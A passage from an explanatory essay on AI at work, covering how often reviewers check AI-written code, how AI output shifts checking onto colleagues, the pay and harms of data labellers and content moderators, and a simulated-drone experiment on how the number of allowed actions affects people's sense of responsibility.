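Reviewers elsewhere also look at AI-written code less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically lower for those with signs of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so it may have more to do with a few prolific contributors than with reviewers' attitudes to AI code.

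AI can shift work to colleagues instead of reducing it. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge, after allowing for their size. eWeek reports that recruiters in the hiring experiment took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones. One of Lee and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT to write marketing material and left another part of the team to check it. This division of labour is reasonable if the team has agreed to it and has the time, but unfair if one employee gets credit for fast work while others fix it.

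None of these studies measured reviewers' fatigue. The nearest evidence comes from the software company, where the share of developers' activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. That figure covers all their work, not only reviewing.

### Labellers and moderators

The people who do the most unpleasant checking may work far from the companies that benefit from it. Data labellers sort and describe the examples AI learns from, and content moderators decide which posts a platform should remove. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an OpenAI contractor, had labelled passages describing sexual abuse and violence to help make ChatGPT safer, for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health.

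Users benefit from this work while moderators suffer the harm, which makes it a matter of justice as well as non-maleficence. Consent matters less than usual when workers have few other ways to earn a living. Filtering software could spare moderators some of the worst material, but someone has to label examples to train it, which may only shift the exposure to a poorer country. Removing people altogether would leave users with nobody to appeal to when the software wrongly deletes a post. If the work is necessary, the companies that benefit from it owe workers, including those hired through contractors, decent pay, limits on exposure, psychological care and the right to refuse material without losing their jobs.

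### Who feels responsible

Patients tend to want a human to be responsible for what AI does. In the radiology survey, 71 per cent thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9 per cent disagreed. Whether a person feels responsible depends partly on how the software presents the choice, according to the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*.

In that experiment, 274 people watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. Each time the drone got into difficulty, the screen showed six actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI that left six, four, two or one of the actions available and blocked the rest. In the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

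People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two, four and six did not differ significantly. The single-action group also made better and faster decisions, because in the earlier flights the AI had left them only the right action. Blocking some of the wrong actions but leaving a choice did not measurably improve decisions, so the only restriction that made the drone safer in this experiment also weakened people's sense of responsibility.

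Participants' views of the developer did not differ between the groups. The evidence on blaming the AI is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change but its results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups without clearly stating its direction. Participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible, although most philosophers deny that software can be morally responsible.

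Nobody could have prevented the last crash, yet people with two options felt as responsible for what happened as people with six. Two real options may therefore be enough for an employer that wants its staff to take oversight seriously. But an employer that wants someone to blame could add a useless second button and leave its staff feeling guilty about accidents they had no power to stop. The participants were mostly untrained and no real drone crashed, so professionals might judge themselves differently. The researchers also did not ask how responsible the company that deployed the drone was, although in a real accident it would have chosen both the software and the number of buttons.
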